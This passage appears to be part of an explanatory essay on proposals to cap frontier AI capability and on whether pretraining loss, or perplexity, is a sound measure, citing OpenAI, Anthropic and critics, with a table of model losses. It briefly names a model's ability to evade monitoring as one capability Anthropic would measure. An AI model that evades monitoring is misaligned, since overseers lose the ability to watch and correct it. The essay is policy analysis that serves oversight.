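Ten days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on the most capable systems. They want developers to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future.

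Setting a limit requires a measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity earlier that month. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between ten equally likely words. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions. Like enrichment for uranium, perplexity would be a single number that everyone could use to judge how close a project is to the danger line.

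Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own losses and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but thought loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss describes a model after the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. It does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems. The figures below for four OpenAI models come from oaoage's account of the reply, *開発の歩みを測る物差しに、事前学習の損失だけでは足りない* (2026).

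| Model | Loss | Index of overall capability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss but are more than 15 points apart in capability. GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four, yet scores well below o3. A limit on loss could therefore allow a more capable model while blocking a less capable one. Developers could also change their models' loss by adjusting the training or the format of the test. A limit might also lead developers to use more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous.

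Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much a cap on perplexity might slow progress. Among open-weight models that reason step by step, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the most advanced private models behaved the same way, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown might be smaller, because developers would put all their effort into methods the cap didn't restrict.

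Half speed could still be valuable if safety researchers used the extra time well. Tenobrus, of the evaluation group METR, argued in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that perplexity may be a better measure than computing power because much of AI's progress comes from using computing power more efficiently. Anthropic prefers to combine several measures, including how well a model can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. A combination would be harder to cheat but also harder to turn into a simple rule.

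Kaplan and Pachocki disagree more about the measure than the aim, and neither has solved the problem of enforcement. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education researcher Downes (2026) wrote that OpenAI's two principles amounted to no limits at all. When Amodei called for slower development in September, Karpf (2026) agreed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the commercial race was dangerous, but objected to letting the industry police itself, especially at the suggestion of the company that was winning. The same objection applies to limits that companies set and measure for themselves. Each developer calculates its loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the losses fall but not the losses themselves. They would need a common test to tell whether anyone had exceeded a shared limit.
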